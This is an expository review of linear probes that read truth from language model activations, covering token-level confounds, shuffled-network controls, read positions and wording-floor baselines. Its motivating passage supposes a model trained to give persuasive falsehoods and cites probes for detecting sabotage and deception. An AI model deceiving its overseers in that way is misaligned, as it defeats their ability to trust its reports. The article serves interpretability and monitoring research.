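# Reading truth from language model activations with linear probes: token-level confounds, control features and test datasets

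## Linear probes, truth and token-level features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and predicts some property of that text. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. In work on large language models, the property is often truth. Researchers run true and false statements through a model, fit a probe to the resulting activations, and report how often the probe classifies new statements correctly. A high score may mean that something inside the model tracks truth, or it may have another cause, such as particular words appearing more often in the true statements.

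Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a first wave of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a network's layers. Later, Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a truth direction without truth labels, using pairs of statements with opposite truth values. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained classifiers on statements that people had labelled true or false. Critics soon found that these probes failed on basic cases, for example statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by building cleaner datasets.

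Researchers hope that truth probes can check a model without relying on its own answers. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that writes economic forecasts and is trained on a human reader's feedback. If the reader rewards reports that merely sound convincing, training may favour persuasive falsehoods, and the model's answers about whether a sentence is true may be biased in the same way. A probe that reads its internal state might avoid that bias. In current work, *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes to sabotage and deception, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) trains truthfulness probes on Chinese models. Probes also need little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) cites a probe for flagging high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned monitor models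 while using up to a million times less compute.

### Tokens, layers and the read position

A fixed procedure cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the language model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the current vectors to compute what it adds at every token position, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from other positions, so the vector at the end of a sentence can contain information about its beginning. In the models discussed here, the vector at a given position depends only on that token and the ones before it.

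An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, each residual-stream activation has 5,120 entries. Even a short sentence produces hundreds of activations, and the probe usually receives only one. The token position it comes from is called the read position.

Probes on statements usually read the activation at the final full stop. Marks and Tegmark chose this position after an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved the activations. Then they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Toronto run, and measured how far the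 model's answer moved towards TRUE. The replacement had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the model's answer. They interpreted the activations around the full stop as carrying information about the whole statement, and for this model they read them at layer 15.

Researchers commonly read probes at different token positions. Bajwa and Poesio compare the score at the last token with the average score over all tokens in a passage, and find that which works better depends on the behaviour and the data. A probe's score is therefore specific to the layer and position where it is read, and a probe for the same label may give a different score one token earlier.

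### Fitting a probe

Write x for an activation. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of x, which together form a vector w, and a single number b that sets the threshold. Its score is

s(x) = w · x + b,

where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The probe answers "true" when s(x) is above zero. A logistic probe also turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))). To fit it, the researcher labels each training statement y = +1 or y = −1 and searches for the w and b that make the average of

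log(1 + e^(−y·s(x)))

as small as possible. The quantity is large when the score has the wrong sign and shrinks towards zero as the score moves further to the right side. The language model itself does not change during the fit. Which class counts as positive is a convention: *Telling FIBS* gives +1 to falsehoods. Most researchers also rescale the activations first and add a penalty on large weights, since with thousands of weights and a few thousand statements a probe can fit accidents of the training data.

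A mean-difference probe needs no search. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), averages those of the false statements (μ⁻), and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The score of a new activation is θ · x, and a natural threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

An invented example with two entries per activation shows how the methods differ. Suppose that a false statement about an ordinary city sits at (0, 0), that truth adds (2, 0), and that mentioning a capital adds (3, 3). The two false statements are then at (0, 0) and (3, 3), and the two true ones are at (2, 0) and (5, 3). The averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (3.5, 1.5), so their difference is θ = (2, 0), which is exactly what truth adds. When used as a classifier, this probe scores the false statements 0 and 6 and the true ones 4 and 10. The threshold is 5, so it gets two of the four wrong. Logistic regression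 finds the direction (1, −1), which gives both false statements a score of 0 and both true ones a score of 2, so a threshold of 1 separates them. With w = (4, −4) and b = −4, the probe gives each true statement a probability of about 0.98.

The logistic probe classifies better because its direction is tilted away from the truth direction, which cancels the influence of capitals. Marks and Tegmark describe this effect and correct the mean-difference probe to θ · Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. They prove that if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds. So a direction that classifies the data well may not be the direction in which activations change with truth.

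Accuracy is the share of held-out statements, often a random fifth of the dataset, that the probe classifies correctly. The other common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and below 0.5 the probe ranks negatives above positives more often than not. In the example, the mean-difference probe has an accuracy of 50 per cent but an AUROC of 0.75, because it ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly.

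### The city statements and their labels

Two of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, `cities` and `neg_cities`, supply most of the examples that follow. Each holds about 1,500 statements on one template.

| Statement | Dataset | Contains "not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Baghdad is in Iraq. | `cities` | no | true |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | `cities` | no | false |
| The city of Baghdad is not in China. | `neg_cities` | yes | true |
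| The city of Baghdad is not in Iraq. | `neg_cities` | yes | false |

To build `cities`, Marks and Tegmark took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list. They dropped city-states and cities that share a name with another listed city, and kept only widely recognised countries. Every city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one, drawn in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. China has many large cities, so if the wrong countries had been drawn evenly, a probe could have scored well by labelling every statement containing "China" as true. `neg_cities` contains the same statements with "not" inserted, which reverses every label.

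These datasets label a statement "true" if it is factually correct, meaning that the city is where the statement places it. The label does not record what the model would answer, whether anyone is being honest, or whether a reply follows instructions. Marks and Tegmark also concede that statements this simple cannot separate truth from related properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because nearly everyone who knows the cities agrees about them.

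### Four claims that rest on one score

People cite probe scores to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim, that some method can recover the label from the activation, is nearly trivial. The model computes its activations from the text, and *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats the standard point that a flexible enough classifier recovers any property that is computable from the input. A large neural network used as a probe might do the task itself.

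A stronger claim is that a *linear* probe can recover the label. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the usual reason for using only linear probes, which is that a nonlinear classifier could succeed through complicated boundaries that match no direction in the residual stream. But when a linear probe fails, the label may still be present in another form, or at another layer or position.

A high score is weak evidence that the model computed the property, even when the probe is linear, though many readers make that inference. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists a known difficulty: on some tasks, probes reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) fits probes to a model doing sums and treats accuracy near 100 per cent as a sign that the model has formed a stable representation of, for instance, a carry. But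 two digits produce a carry when their sum reaches ten, and a linear probe can add values and compare the total with a threshold. If the activation held the sizes of the two digits along fixed directions, the probe could compute the carry itself.

Testing the strongest of the four claims, that the model uses the property when it produces its output, requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to `cities`, added the probe's direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels the false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The mean-difference direction reached 0.77 and the logistic direction 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. *Decodability is Not Causality*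 (2026) reports a similar gap. Removing components of the activation that matter both to the probe and to the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number that matter only to the probe, so some of what a probe reads has little or no effect on the output.

Because of token-level confounds, the second claim does not establish the third. A linear probe may recover the label accurately even if the model has done nothing to compute it beyond preserving information about which words were in the input.

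### Token-level features and linear accessibility

A token-level feature is a property of the input that depends only on which tokens occur in it, such as whether a statement contains "not", ends in "China", or opens with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Checking for one takes a short list of tokens and no knowledge of cities. The truth of a `cities` statement depends on how the city and country are paired, since "Baghdad" and "China" each occur in both true and false statements. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a table of every city with its country would also determine truth from the words, and any label that follows from the text is in that sense fixed by its tokens. In practice, a feature counts as token-level if a simple rule about individual words, fitted on some statements, predicts the label on others.

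The phrase "token-level" has another use in this literature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe trained on "token-level activations", meaning that it receives an activation from every token of a reply instead of one from the end. Researchers may also label each token separately, for example by marking only "Vietnam" as wrong in "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." This per-token label is not a token-level feature, because it depends on the city named earlier, and "Vietnam" would be right if that city were Hanoi.

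A feature is linearly accessible when a linear probe recovers it on new examples at a stated layer and read position. A feature can be linearly accessible even if the model does not use it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim that something is linearly represented has no definite meaning unless it specifies the model, the location, the exact feature and the dataset.

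In one case from their survey, researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games, with each move as a token, and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes for black against white reached 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99 per cent. The two descriptions carry nearly the same information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other, but a weighted sum of the model's activations could recover only the second accurately.

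A feature can be token-level, linearly accessible, both or neither. The presence of "not" is both. Marks and Tegmark found that the activations of negated statements shifted as a group away from those of the originals. Whether an Othello piece is "mine or yours" is linearly accessible but not token-level, because pieces change owner during play and the order of the moves matters. Whether the piece is black or white is neither token-level nor linearly accessible in the same model. Whether a `cities` statement ends in "China" is token-level but not linearly accessible at the word "of". Every statement in the dataset begins "The city of", and the model has processed only those words at that point, so the probe receives the same vector each time.

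Testing a probing method requires a feature that is known to be linearly accessible in the model's activations but is not token-level. If the feature is token-level, a high score may reflect only the words in the input. If nobody knows whether the model represents the feature linearly, a low score could be due to either the method or the feature. In 2024, a follow-up check on experiments that Sam Marks had run on LLaMA-2-13B used 10,000 inputs, but each feature it tested failed one of these two conditions. The discussion that followed raised the questions of which features meet both conditions and how small a dataset can show that they do.

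## How a word's identity reaches the probe

A probe receives the activation at one token position, but the words that decide the label are often elsewhere in the text. The probe can detect those words only if the model has copied information about them to the probed position. A word's identity is easiest to read at the word's own position, where the model does not have to copy anything.

### At the word's own position

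The vector that a model looks up for a token is called the token's embedding. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 of them, one for each token in its vocabulary. If the token is "banana", the activation at some later layer is

x = e(banana) + r,

where e(banana) is the embedding and r is the sum of everything the layers have added up to that point.

Suppose that every input ends in either "banana" or "shed", and a probe uses the activation at the last token to tell which. The probe's weights could be w = e(banana) − e(shed). If r, which the layers add to the embedding, were always the same, inputs ending in "banana" would score higher than inputs ending in "shed" by w · w, the squared length of the difference between the two embeddings. In practice r varies with the rest of the text, which spreads out the scores within each group and can make the groups overlap. Fitting the probe adjusts the weights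 to reduce this overlap. The probe fails only if the layers cancel the difference between the embeddings or add so much other variation that the probe can't detect it.

A probe can detect a word's identity even if the model is untrained. Suppose we fill the embedding table at random with entries of +1 and −1. With 5,120 entries per token, the vectors for "banana" and "shed" will differ in about 2,560 places. Each token's vector is the same every time it occurs, so a probe can learn to tell the two words apart from a modest number of examples. Detecting a word at its own position is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about the word.

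Training can even make a token harder to identify. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, fitted linear probes to Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b that predict a token from a single activation. Each layer had five probes, which predicted the token at the read position, the three before it and the one after it. They trained the probes on about 428,000 tokens of general text and, for Llama-2-7b, tested them on 5,063 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. At the last token of a prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy in predicting that token and the ones before it dropped steeply in the early layers. Accuracy did not drop this way at the other tokens. The same loss appeared in Wikipedia articles, at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces.

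Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which indicates the word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces such pieces with a representation of the whole word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) looks for this representation by splitting words that normally form a single token into two to five pieces and measuring how often the activation at the last piece yields the original word. The rate rose after the fourth layer, peaked around layers 16 and 17, and then fell.

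The probes in the erasure experiment choose among all the tokens in the vocabulary. Separating two words is easier, and a probe may still do it after the model has replaced the pieces, because the representations of two whole words also differ.

### At a later position

The residual stream at the next position begins with the next token's embedding, and at that point it contains nothing about the token before. In the models discussed here, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. In simplified form, an attention step at position t adds

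a₁Mx₁ + a₂Mx₂ + … + aₜMxₜ

to the residual stream. Here x₁ to xₜ are the vectors at the positions up to t, M is a matrix of weights that stays the same for every position, and a₁ to aₜ are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The model calculates these numbers afresh for each text, from the vectors themselves. Every layer runs many such steps in parallel, each with its own matrix.

Take two texts that are identical except that one ends in "true banana" and the other in "false banana". Before the first attention step, the vector at the last position is e(banana) in both, so a probe for "true" against "false" can only guess. Suppose that the last position then gives the position before it a weight of a. The attention step adds a · M e(true) in one text and a · M e(false) in the other, and the two vectors now differ by roughly

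a · M(e(true) − e(false)).

If a is close to zero, or if M maps the two embeddings to nearly the same vector, the probe still gets almost no information about which word appeared. A later layer may or may not copy the word.

Training adjusts the attention weights to improve next-token prediction, so there is no general reason to expect the model to copy every word to every later position. But trained Llama models often copy the preceding token. In the erasure experiment, information about "Star" must have reached the position of "Wars" before it could fade there.

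### Copying in a shuffled network

Marks tested what survives without training, using LLaMA-2-13B and the city statements. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements in `cities` and "Bob:" in front of the rest, and gave each negated statement the same name as its original. Each statement then had three yes/no labels: `has_alice`, `has_not` and `label`, which here records whether the statement is true. For example, "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." is positive for `has_alice` and `has_not` and negative for `label`. The probes read the layer 14 activation at the final full stop. Marks meant this to be the same activation he and Tegmark had used, which they numbered layer 15 in their paper. He fitted the probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

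Marks then repeated the probing on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. For each parameter, meaning each matrix or list of weights, he permuted the entries along the last dimension, so a row such as (3, 1, 2) might become (2, 3, 1). This erases what training had stored in the arrangement of the weights but keeps basic statistics such as their average size and spread, which is why he preferred it to drawing new weights at random.

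The probes still recovered `has_alice` and `has_not` from the shuffled network. They did not recover `label`, and they did no better than a simple rule on the exclusive-or of `has_alice` and `has_not`. Marks found the success on single words unsurprising, because even a scrambled embedding of "Alice" is the same every time "Alice" occurs.

The word also has to travel from the start of the statement to the full stop. An attention step can carry it there without training, because the weights a₁ to aₜ always add up to 1 and so some information always moves. In a shuffled network the attention is no longer aimed at anything useful. As a rough picture, suppose that it spreads evenly over the dozen or so tokens of "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Then "Alice" supplies a twelfth of what the step adds at the full stop, and changing the name to "Bob" shifts the vector there by

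M(e(Alice) − e(Bob)) / 12.

The shift is the same in every statement of that length, and the probe only has to detect it against the variation from different cities and countries. The same reasoning applies to "not".

Truth does not produce a shift of this kind. The true and false statements in `cities` contain almost the same mix of words, because the dataset is balanced by city and by country. An attention step that adds up the words regardless of which city is paired with which country therefore gives the two groups almost the same average vector. To separate them, a network has to relate the city to the country, and the shuffled network has lost whatever did this in LLaMA-2-13B.

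The experiment shows that a probe can detect "not" at the full stop, about seven words after the statement begins, even in a network that has learned nothing. A good score on `has_not` is therefore no sign that the trained model handles negation in any special way. The failure on `label` is more informative, because a probe that recovers truth from the trained model but not from its shuffled copy is relying on something the model learned in training.

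The shuffled network has a weakness as a baseline for single words, though. A trained model copies selectively, so it may carry less information about an irrelevant word to the read position than a network that copies a little of everything. The trained model could therefore score below its shuffled copy on a token-level feature even if the probing procedure were sound.

### The check with 10,000 inputs

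Some of the accuracies on the shuffled network were below 50 per cent, and this prompted Marks to repeat the exercise with a larger dataset. He used 10,000 inputs, each made of four parts in a fixed order:

1. a stretch of random text generated by LLaMA-13B, the predecessor of LLaMA-2-13B, at temperature 0.8 (a setting that makes the choice of words somewhat more predictable than the model's own probabilities would);
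2. either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, according to LLaMA-13B;
3. "true" or "false";
4. "banana" or "shed".

An invented example of this form is "We packed the car and drove to the beach true shed", where "beach" is the likely continuation. The probes read the activation at the last token. Marks fitted them to three labels, including one he called `label` that is unrelated to truth.

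| Feature | What it records | Tokens between the deciding word and the read position | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `has_banana` | whether the last token is "banana" or "shed" | none: the probe reads the word itself | it is token-level |
| `has_true` | whether the second-last token is "true" or "false" | none, but the probe reads the next token | it is token-level |
| `label` | whether the third-last token is the most likely or the 100th most likely | one | nobody knows whether it is linearly accessible |

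Marks ran the probes on LLaMA-2-13B and on the shuffled network, and charted the accuracies. He was "a bit surprised" by how badly LLaMA-2-13B did on `has_true`, since the presence of a particular word ought to be among the easiest things to read. In hindsight he thought the result made sense, because the probe reads the last token and "true" or "false" is the token before it.

This explanation fits the way attention works. At the last position, the residual stream starts from the embedding of "banana" or "shed", and attention has to copy any trace of "true" or "false" from an earlier position. The word "true" also isn't obviously useful for predicting what comes after random text followed by "true shed", so training may have done little to make the model carry it forward.

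In an earlier run, Marks had probed LLaMA-2-13B on similar inputs, which consisted of random text followed directly by the same two pairs of words. A linear probe for the exclusive-or of `has_true` and `has_banana` had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Among the inputs that end in "banana", that probe distinguishes "false" from "true". It must have used the last activation, because no earlier activation depends on the final word. The last activation in that run therefore contained information about the word before it, so the distance of one token cannot fully explain the low score on `has_true`. The extra token in the larger dataset may have disturbed the copying. Alternatively, the last activation may have encoded "true" differently depending on whether the last word was "banana" or "shed", in which case a single linear probe for `has_true` could fail although the information was there.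 Marks did not determine which explanation was correct, and he described the larger run mostly as a sanity check on the accuracies below 50 per cent.

### What a low score could mean

A low score on `has_banana` would most likely point to a fault in the procedure, such as extracting the wrong position or pairing activations with the wrong labels, because the probe reads the token that decides the label. The model may also have overwritten the token's identity at that position, as it does at the ends of names and split words. A high score would rule out gross errors but establish little else, because the same probe should work on a network with random weights.

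With `has_true`, the same low score has more possible explanations. The model may not have copied the word, or may have copied it only at a layer other than the one probed. It may have copied the word so weakly that the difference was lost in the variation across thousands of unrelated texts. The probe may also have been fitted poorly. Nobody had established beforehand that "true" is linearly accessible one token later, so the low score could mean either a weak probe or missing information. `has_true` is therefore a doubtful test even apart from being token-level.

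`label` has the opposite weakness. No fixed list of words determines it, since "beach" may be the most likely token after one text and the 100th most likely after another, but it may partly track how common a token is. The most likely continuation is often a frequent word or a punctuation mark, while the token in 100th place will tend to be rarer. A rule that calls frequent tokens "likely" would then do better than chance. If enough of the third-last token's identity reached the read position, a probe could use that rule, and a good score would not show that the model had compared the token with its own prediction.

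There is some evidence that language models hold information about likelihood in linear form, but it comes from an easier case, in which the text ends with the likely or unlikely token. The 10,000 inputs are adapted from a dataset of such texts, `likely`, which Marks and Tegmark built to check that their truth probes were not merely detecting probable text. Probes trained on the original dataset were accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where probability and truth are strongly correlated (r = 0.95), so they seem to detect something connected with probability at the end of a text. This does not show whether the model still holds that information after two unrelated words.

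A low score on `label` could also come from the choice of models. LLaMA-13B ranked the tokens, but Marks probed LLaMA-2-13B. LLaMA-2-13B will rank some tokens in a different order, and in those cases even a probe that read its probabilities perfectly would give the wrong answer. This probably matters less than the distance, since a first-ranked and a 100th-ranked token are usually far apart in probability for any competent model.

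### Choosing where to read

Reading truth at the final full stop has the advantage that the token's embedding is the same in every statement, so any difference between two activations must come from information that attention has copied there. At the last word before the full stop, the embedding varies with the word. Marks and Tegmark saw the effect of this when they plotted activations along their directions of greatest variance. The plots separated true statements from false ones at the full stop, but at the last word they sometimes grouped statements by that word instead, for example clustering those ending in "China" whether they were true or false.

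Reading activations at the full stop does not remove token-level features altogether, because attention copies word identities there too. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model plotted, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface properties such as the presence of the token "eighty". In LLaMA-2-13B, the same kind of plot separated true statements from false ones, though in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The largest LLaMA model stored information about whole statements at the full stop less consistently, depending on the context. A read position that suits one model may therefore suit another less well, even within the same family.

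More recent work often assumes that the final token is the right one to probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) justifies this choice on the grounds that each position can attend to everything before it, which the paper says ensures that the last one has gathered information from the entire input. Attention makes this possible but does not ensure it, and the low score on `has_true` suggests that a linear probe may fail to recover even the word immediately before.

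They did, however, test whether it matters which token comes last. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared probes fitted on bare statements with probes fitted on the same statements inside a question. The bare statements end in a full stop and the question ends in "Answer:", so adding the question also changed the final token. To separate the two effects, they added versions of the question with other endings. They compared the fitted directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

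| Input | Token that the probe reads | Similarity to the direction from bare statements |
|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | colon | low |
| Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer. | full stop after "Answer" | low, and nearly the same as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. | full stop after "France" | high |

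Replacing the colon with a full stop had little effect on the truth direction, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes readable. Dropping the word "Answer" changed the direction a lot, bringing it back close to the one from bare statements even though the question was still there. So two probes that both read a full stop after the same question and statement can have very different truth directions, because one full stop comes directly after the statement and the other comes where the model is about to answer.

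The swap test shows only that the final token hardly changes the direction in which truth is encoded after it. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation from their data before they fit a probe. This removes the embedding of the colon, which is the same in every input, and likewise that of the full stop. A probe could presumably still distinguish a colon from a full stop at that position easily.

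Another pair of controls suggests that the ending accounts for part of the effect and the question for the rest. Poulis and colleagues kept "Answer:" at the end but replaced the question with either the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." In most layers, the directions again had low similarity to those from bare statements, but not as low as with the question about correctness. A probe fitted at the end of a bare statement may therefore not work at the end of a prompt. For `cities` and `neg_cities`, probes from bare statements lost much of their performance at certain layers when applied to activations from the question.

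The best layer also varies with the task. Probes on `cities` had an almost perfect AUROC from layer 4 of 32 onwards. For sums with a single operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the AUROC was still about 0.65 at layer 12, and the probes reached their best scores much later. Testing sums at an early layer that looks ideal for simple facts would therefore make the model appear unable to tell right sums from wrong ones. The high early scores on `cities` are also less impressive than they look, because probes from those layers fail on the negated statements.

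Some researchers avoid choosing a single token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use multiple-instance learning, in which one label applies to a whole collection of items, here a statement's token activations, and the classifier has to find the ones that matter. This probe does not need the model to have copied everything relevant to the last position, and it would have had access to "true" and "false" at their own positions. But it also receives every word at the word's own position, where the word can be identified even from an untrained network's activations. The probe can therefore easily pick up on any words that are more common in true statements.

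## How well wording alone predicts the truth label

A probe that can detect individual words can use them to predict truth whenever some words occur more often in true statements than in false ones. Each word can be weak evidence on its own, because a linear classifier adds up the evidence from all of them.

### How weak word cues add up

Take a dataset in which half the statements are true, and suppose that 60 per cent of the statements containing a certain word are true. Seeing that word raises the odds of truth from 1:1 to 1.5:1. If a statement contains five such words, and they occur independently of one another among the true statements and among the false ones, the odds multiply to about 7.6:1, a probability of 88 per cent. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

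log odds = v(word₁) + v(word₂) + … + v(wordₙ),

where v(word) is the logarithm of the word's frequency in true statements divided by its frequency in false ones.

A logistic probe can work as a word-counting classifier if attention has copied a trace of each word to the position the probe reads. The activation there then contains a sum of word vectors, and multiplying that sum by the probe's weights adds one number per word to the score, whatever else the model computes.

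Most texts contain cues for both labels, so wording can predict the right one more accurately when the text is longer. Suppose that each cue points to the right label 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 68 per cent of the time with 5 cues, 85 per cent with 25 and 98 per cent with 101. Real words are not independent, but wording can still predict the label of a long conversation even when a single sentence has too few cues.

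*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used fake-news corpus with a word-counting classifier, chosen because each token has a single weight that anyone can inspect. The auditors can delete the tokens with the largest weights and measure how much the score drops. They also argue that if such a simple classifier nearly solves a benchmark, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence of sophisticated inference.

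An example with invented shares shows how well the word "China" alone could predict whether a city statement is true. Suppose that China has 25 per cent of the listed cities, India and the United States have 10 per cent each, Brazil has 5 per cent, and 46 smaller countries share the rest. If the wrong countries were drawn evenly from all fifty, each country would appear in about 2 per cent of the false statements. China would appear in 25 per cent of the true ones, so about 93 per cent of the statements ending in "China" would be true. A classifier that labels statements about China "true" and all others "false" would be right about 62 per cent of the time. If it also labelled statements about India, the United States and Brazil "true", it would reach 71 per cent without any information about where the cities are.

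### What balancing removes

Marks and Tegmark chose the wrong countries so that each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones. The ratio inside v(word) is therefore close to 1 for every country, and its logarithm is close to 0. City names also have no weight, because the dataset balances them too.

Marks and Tegmark quote a theorem by Belrose and colleagues (2023) that if two classes have the same average vector, the linear predictor with the lowest logistic loss gives every example the same answer. If the vector is a list of word counts and each word is equally common in true and false statements, logistic regression can't predict the label from the counts, however many words it adds up. Combinations of words that occur together may still predict the label, and a linear probe can use them if the model represents them.

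The balance in `cities` cannot be exact, because a Chinese city can't have China as its wrong country. China therefore ends fewer false statements than true ones. With the invented shares above, it would end about 20 per cent of the false statements and 25 per cent of the true ones. Whether this difference matters has to be measured.

### The wording floor

Garg measures how well wording alone predicts the truth label by training classifiers on the text of the statements. Garg counts each statement's n-grams (single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and runs of two to four characters) and gives less weight to those that occur in many statements. Four classifiers then learn to predict the label from these weighted counts: a linear one, two based on decision trees, and a small neural network. Garg uses a held-out part of the training data to choose one of the four, then scores it once on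 the test data to get the wording floor.

The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. The normalised score places the probe between the two:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than wording alone, and a U of 1 means that it recovers everything wording misses. The name "floor" is a little misleading, because a probe can score below it, which makes U negative.

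A classifier trained on the text does worse than a probe, even though the text contains everything that the language model receives. The classifier learns only from the probe's training statements, which cannot teach it the location of a city they don't mention. The language model was trained on far more text, and the probe benefits from that knowledge.

For published language-model probes, Garg sets the ceiling to 1. The formula then simplifies to

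U = 1 − (1 − probe) / (1 − floor),

which is the share of the wording classifier's errors that the probe avoids, if both scores are accuracies.

### Probes for a user's age and gender

Garg applied the method to probes that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 as evidence that Llama-2-Chat-13B forms an internal representation of its user. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with given attributes, then trained linear probes to recover those attributes from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations. Their reading probes use activations from after a prompt that asks the model about the user. Their control probes, which steer the model, use activations from the end of the user's message.

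| Attribute | Chance | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

An accuracy of 0.94 on gender looks impressive next to chance. Against the floor, it gives

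U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25.

Garg reports 0.27, presumably from unrounded figures. Neither number means much, because U is divided by the small gap between the floor and a perfect score, which magnifies any error in the floor. The floor's interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. Raising the floor from 0.92 to 0.93 lowers U by about 11 points, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 would lower U by about a quarter of a point. The effect is larger still for education, where a control probe four points below the floor has a U of −1.17, so Garg compares the raw scores there. All the reading probes fall within the floor's interval, and all the control probes fall below its central estimate.

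The wording classifier does about as well on the user's turns alone, so the cues are in what the role-played users write. When Garg trained it on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg concludes that part of the cue is the writing style of the model that played the user. This explanation fits age and socioeconomic status better than gender. For gender, training on Llama-2-Chat conversations instead of GPT-3.5 ones raised accuracy on the Llama-2-Chat conversations only from 0.76 to 0.77, so the gender cues in those conversations may be weaker.

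A probe at or below the floor does not show that the model lacks a representation of its user. The role-players wrote these conversations to reveal the attribute, which leaves almost no room to detect anything beyond the text. An activation may also have lost some word information while gaining something else. To test for this, Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing in 2021, which checks whether a classifier given both the baseline features and the activation beats one given only the baseline features. Garg shows that, in the idealised case of perfect predictors and unlimited data, U can understate but not overstate what activations add to the wording.

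### The floors of the truth datasets

Garg also computed floors for Marks and Tegmark's datasets, training and testing on different statements from the same dataset. Chance is 0.50 for almost every dataset and 0.51 for the two Spanish ones.

| Dataset | Wording floor (95% interval) | Implication for a probe trained and tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | a high score needs more than these word cues |
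| `neg_cities` | 0.45 (0.39–0.50) | the same |
| `sp_en_trans` (Spanish words) | 0.65 (0.52–0.76) | wording may help, but the estimate is loose |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` (the same, negated) | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) | no sign that wording helps |
| `common_claim_true_false` | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) | part of a moderate score may come from wording |
| `larger_than` | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | even a perfect score shows almost nothing |
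| `smaller_than` | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) | the same |

Balancing `cities` evidently worked, and any remaining imbalance in the country names is too small for these classifiers to use. With a floor of about 0.50, a probe that scored 0.95 would have a U of 0.90, and moving the floor by a few points would barely change that. Such a probe would be using something that the model contributes, but this need not be truth. It could be the statement's probability, because truth in `cities` correlates strongly (r = 0.85) with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement.

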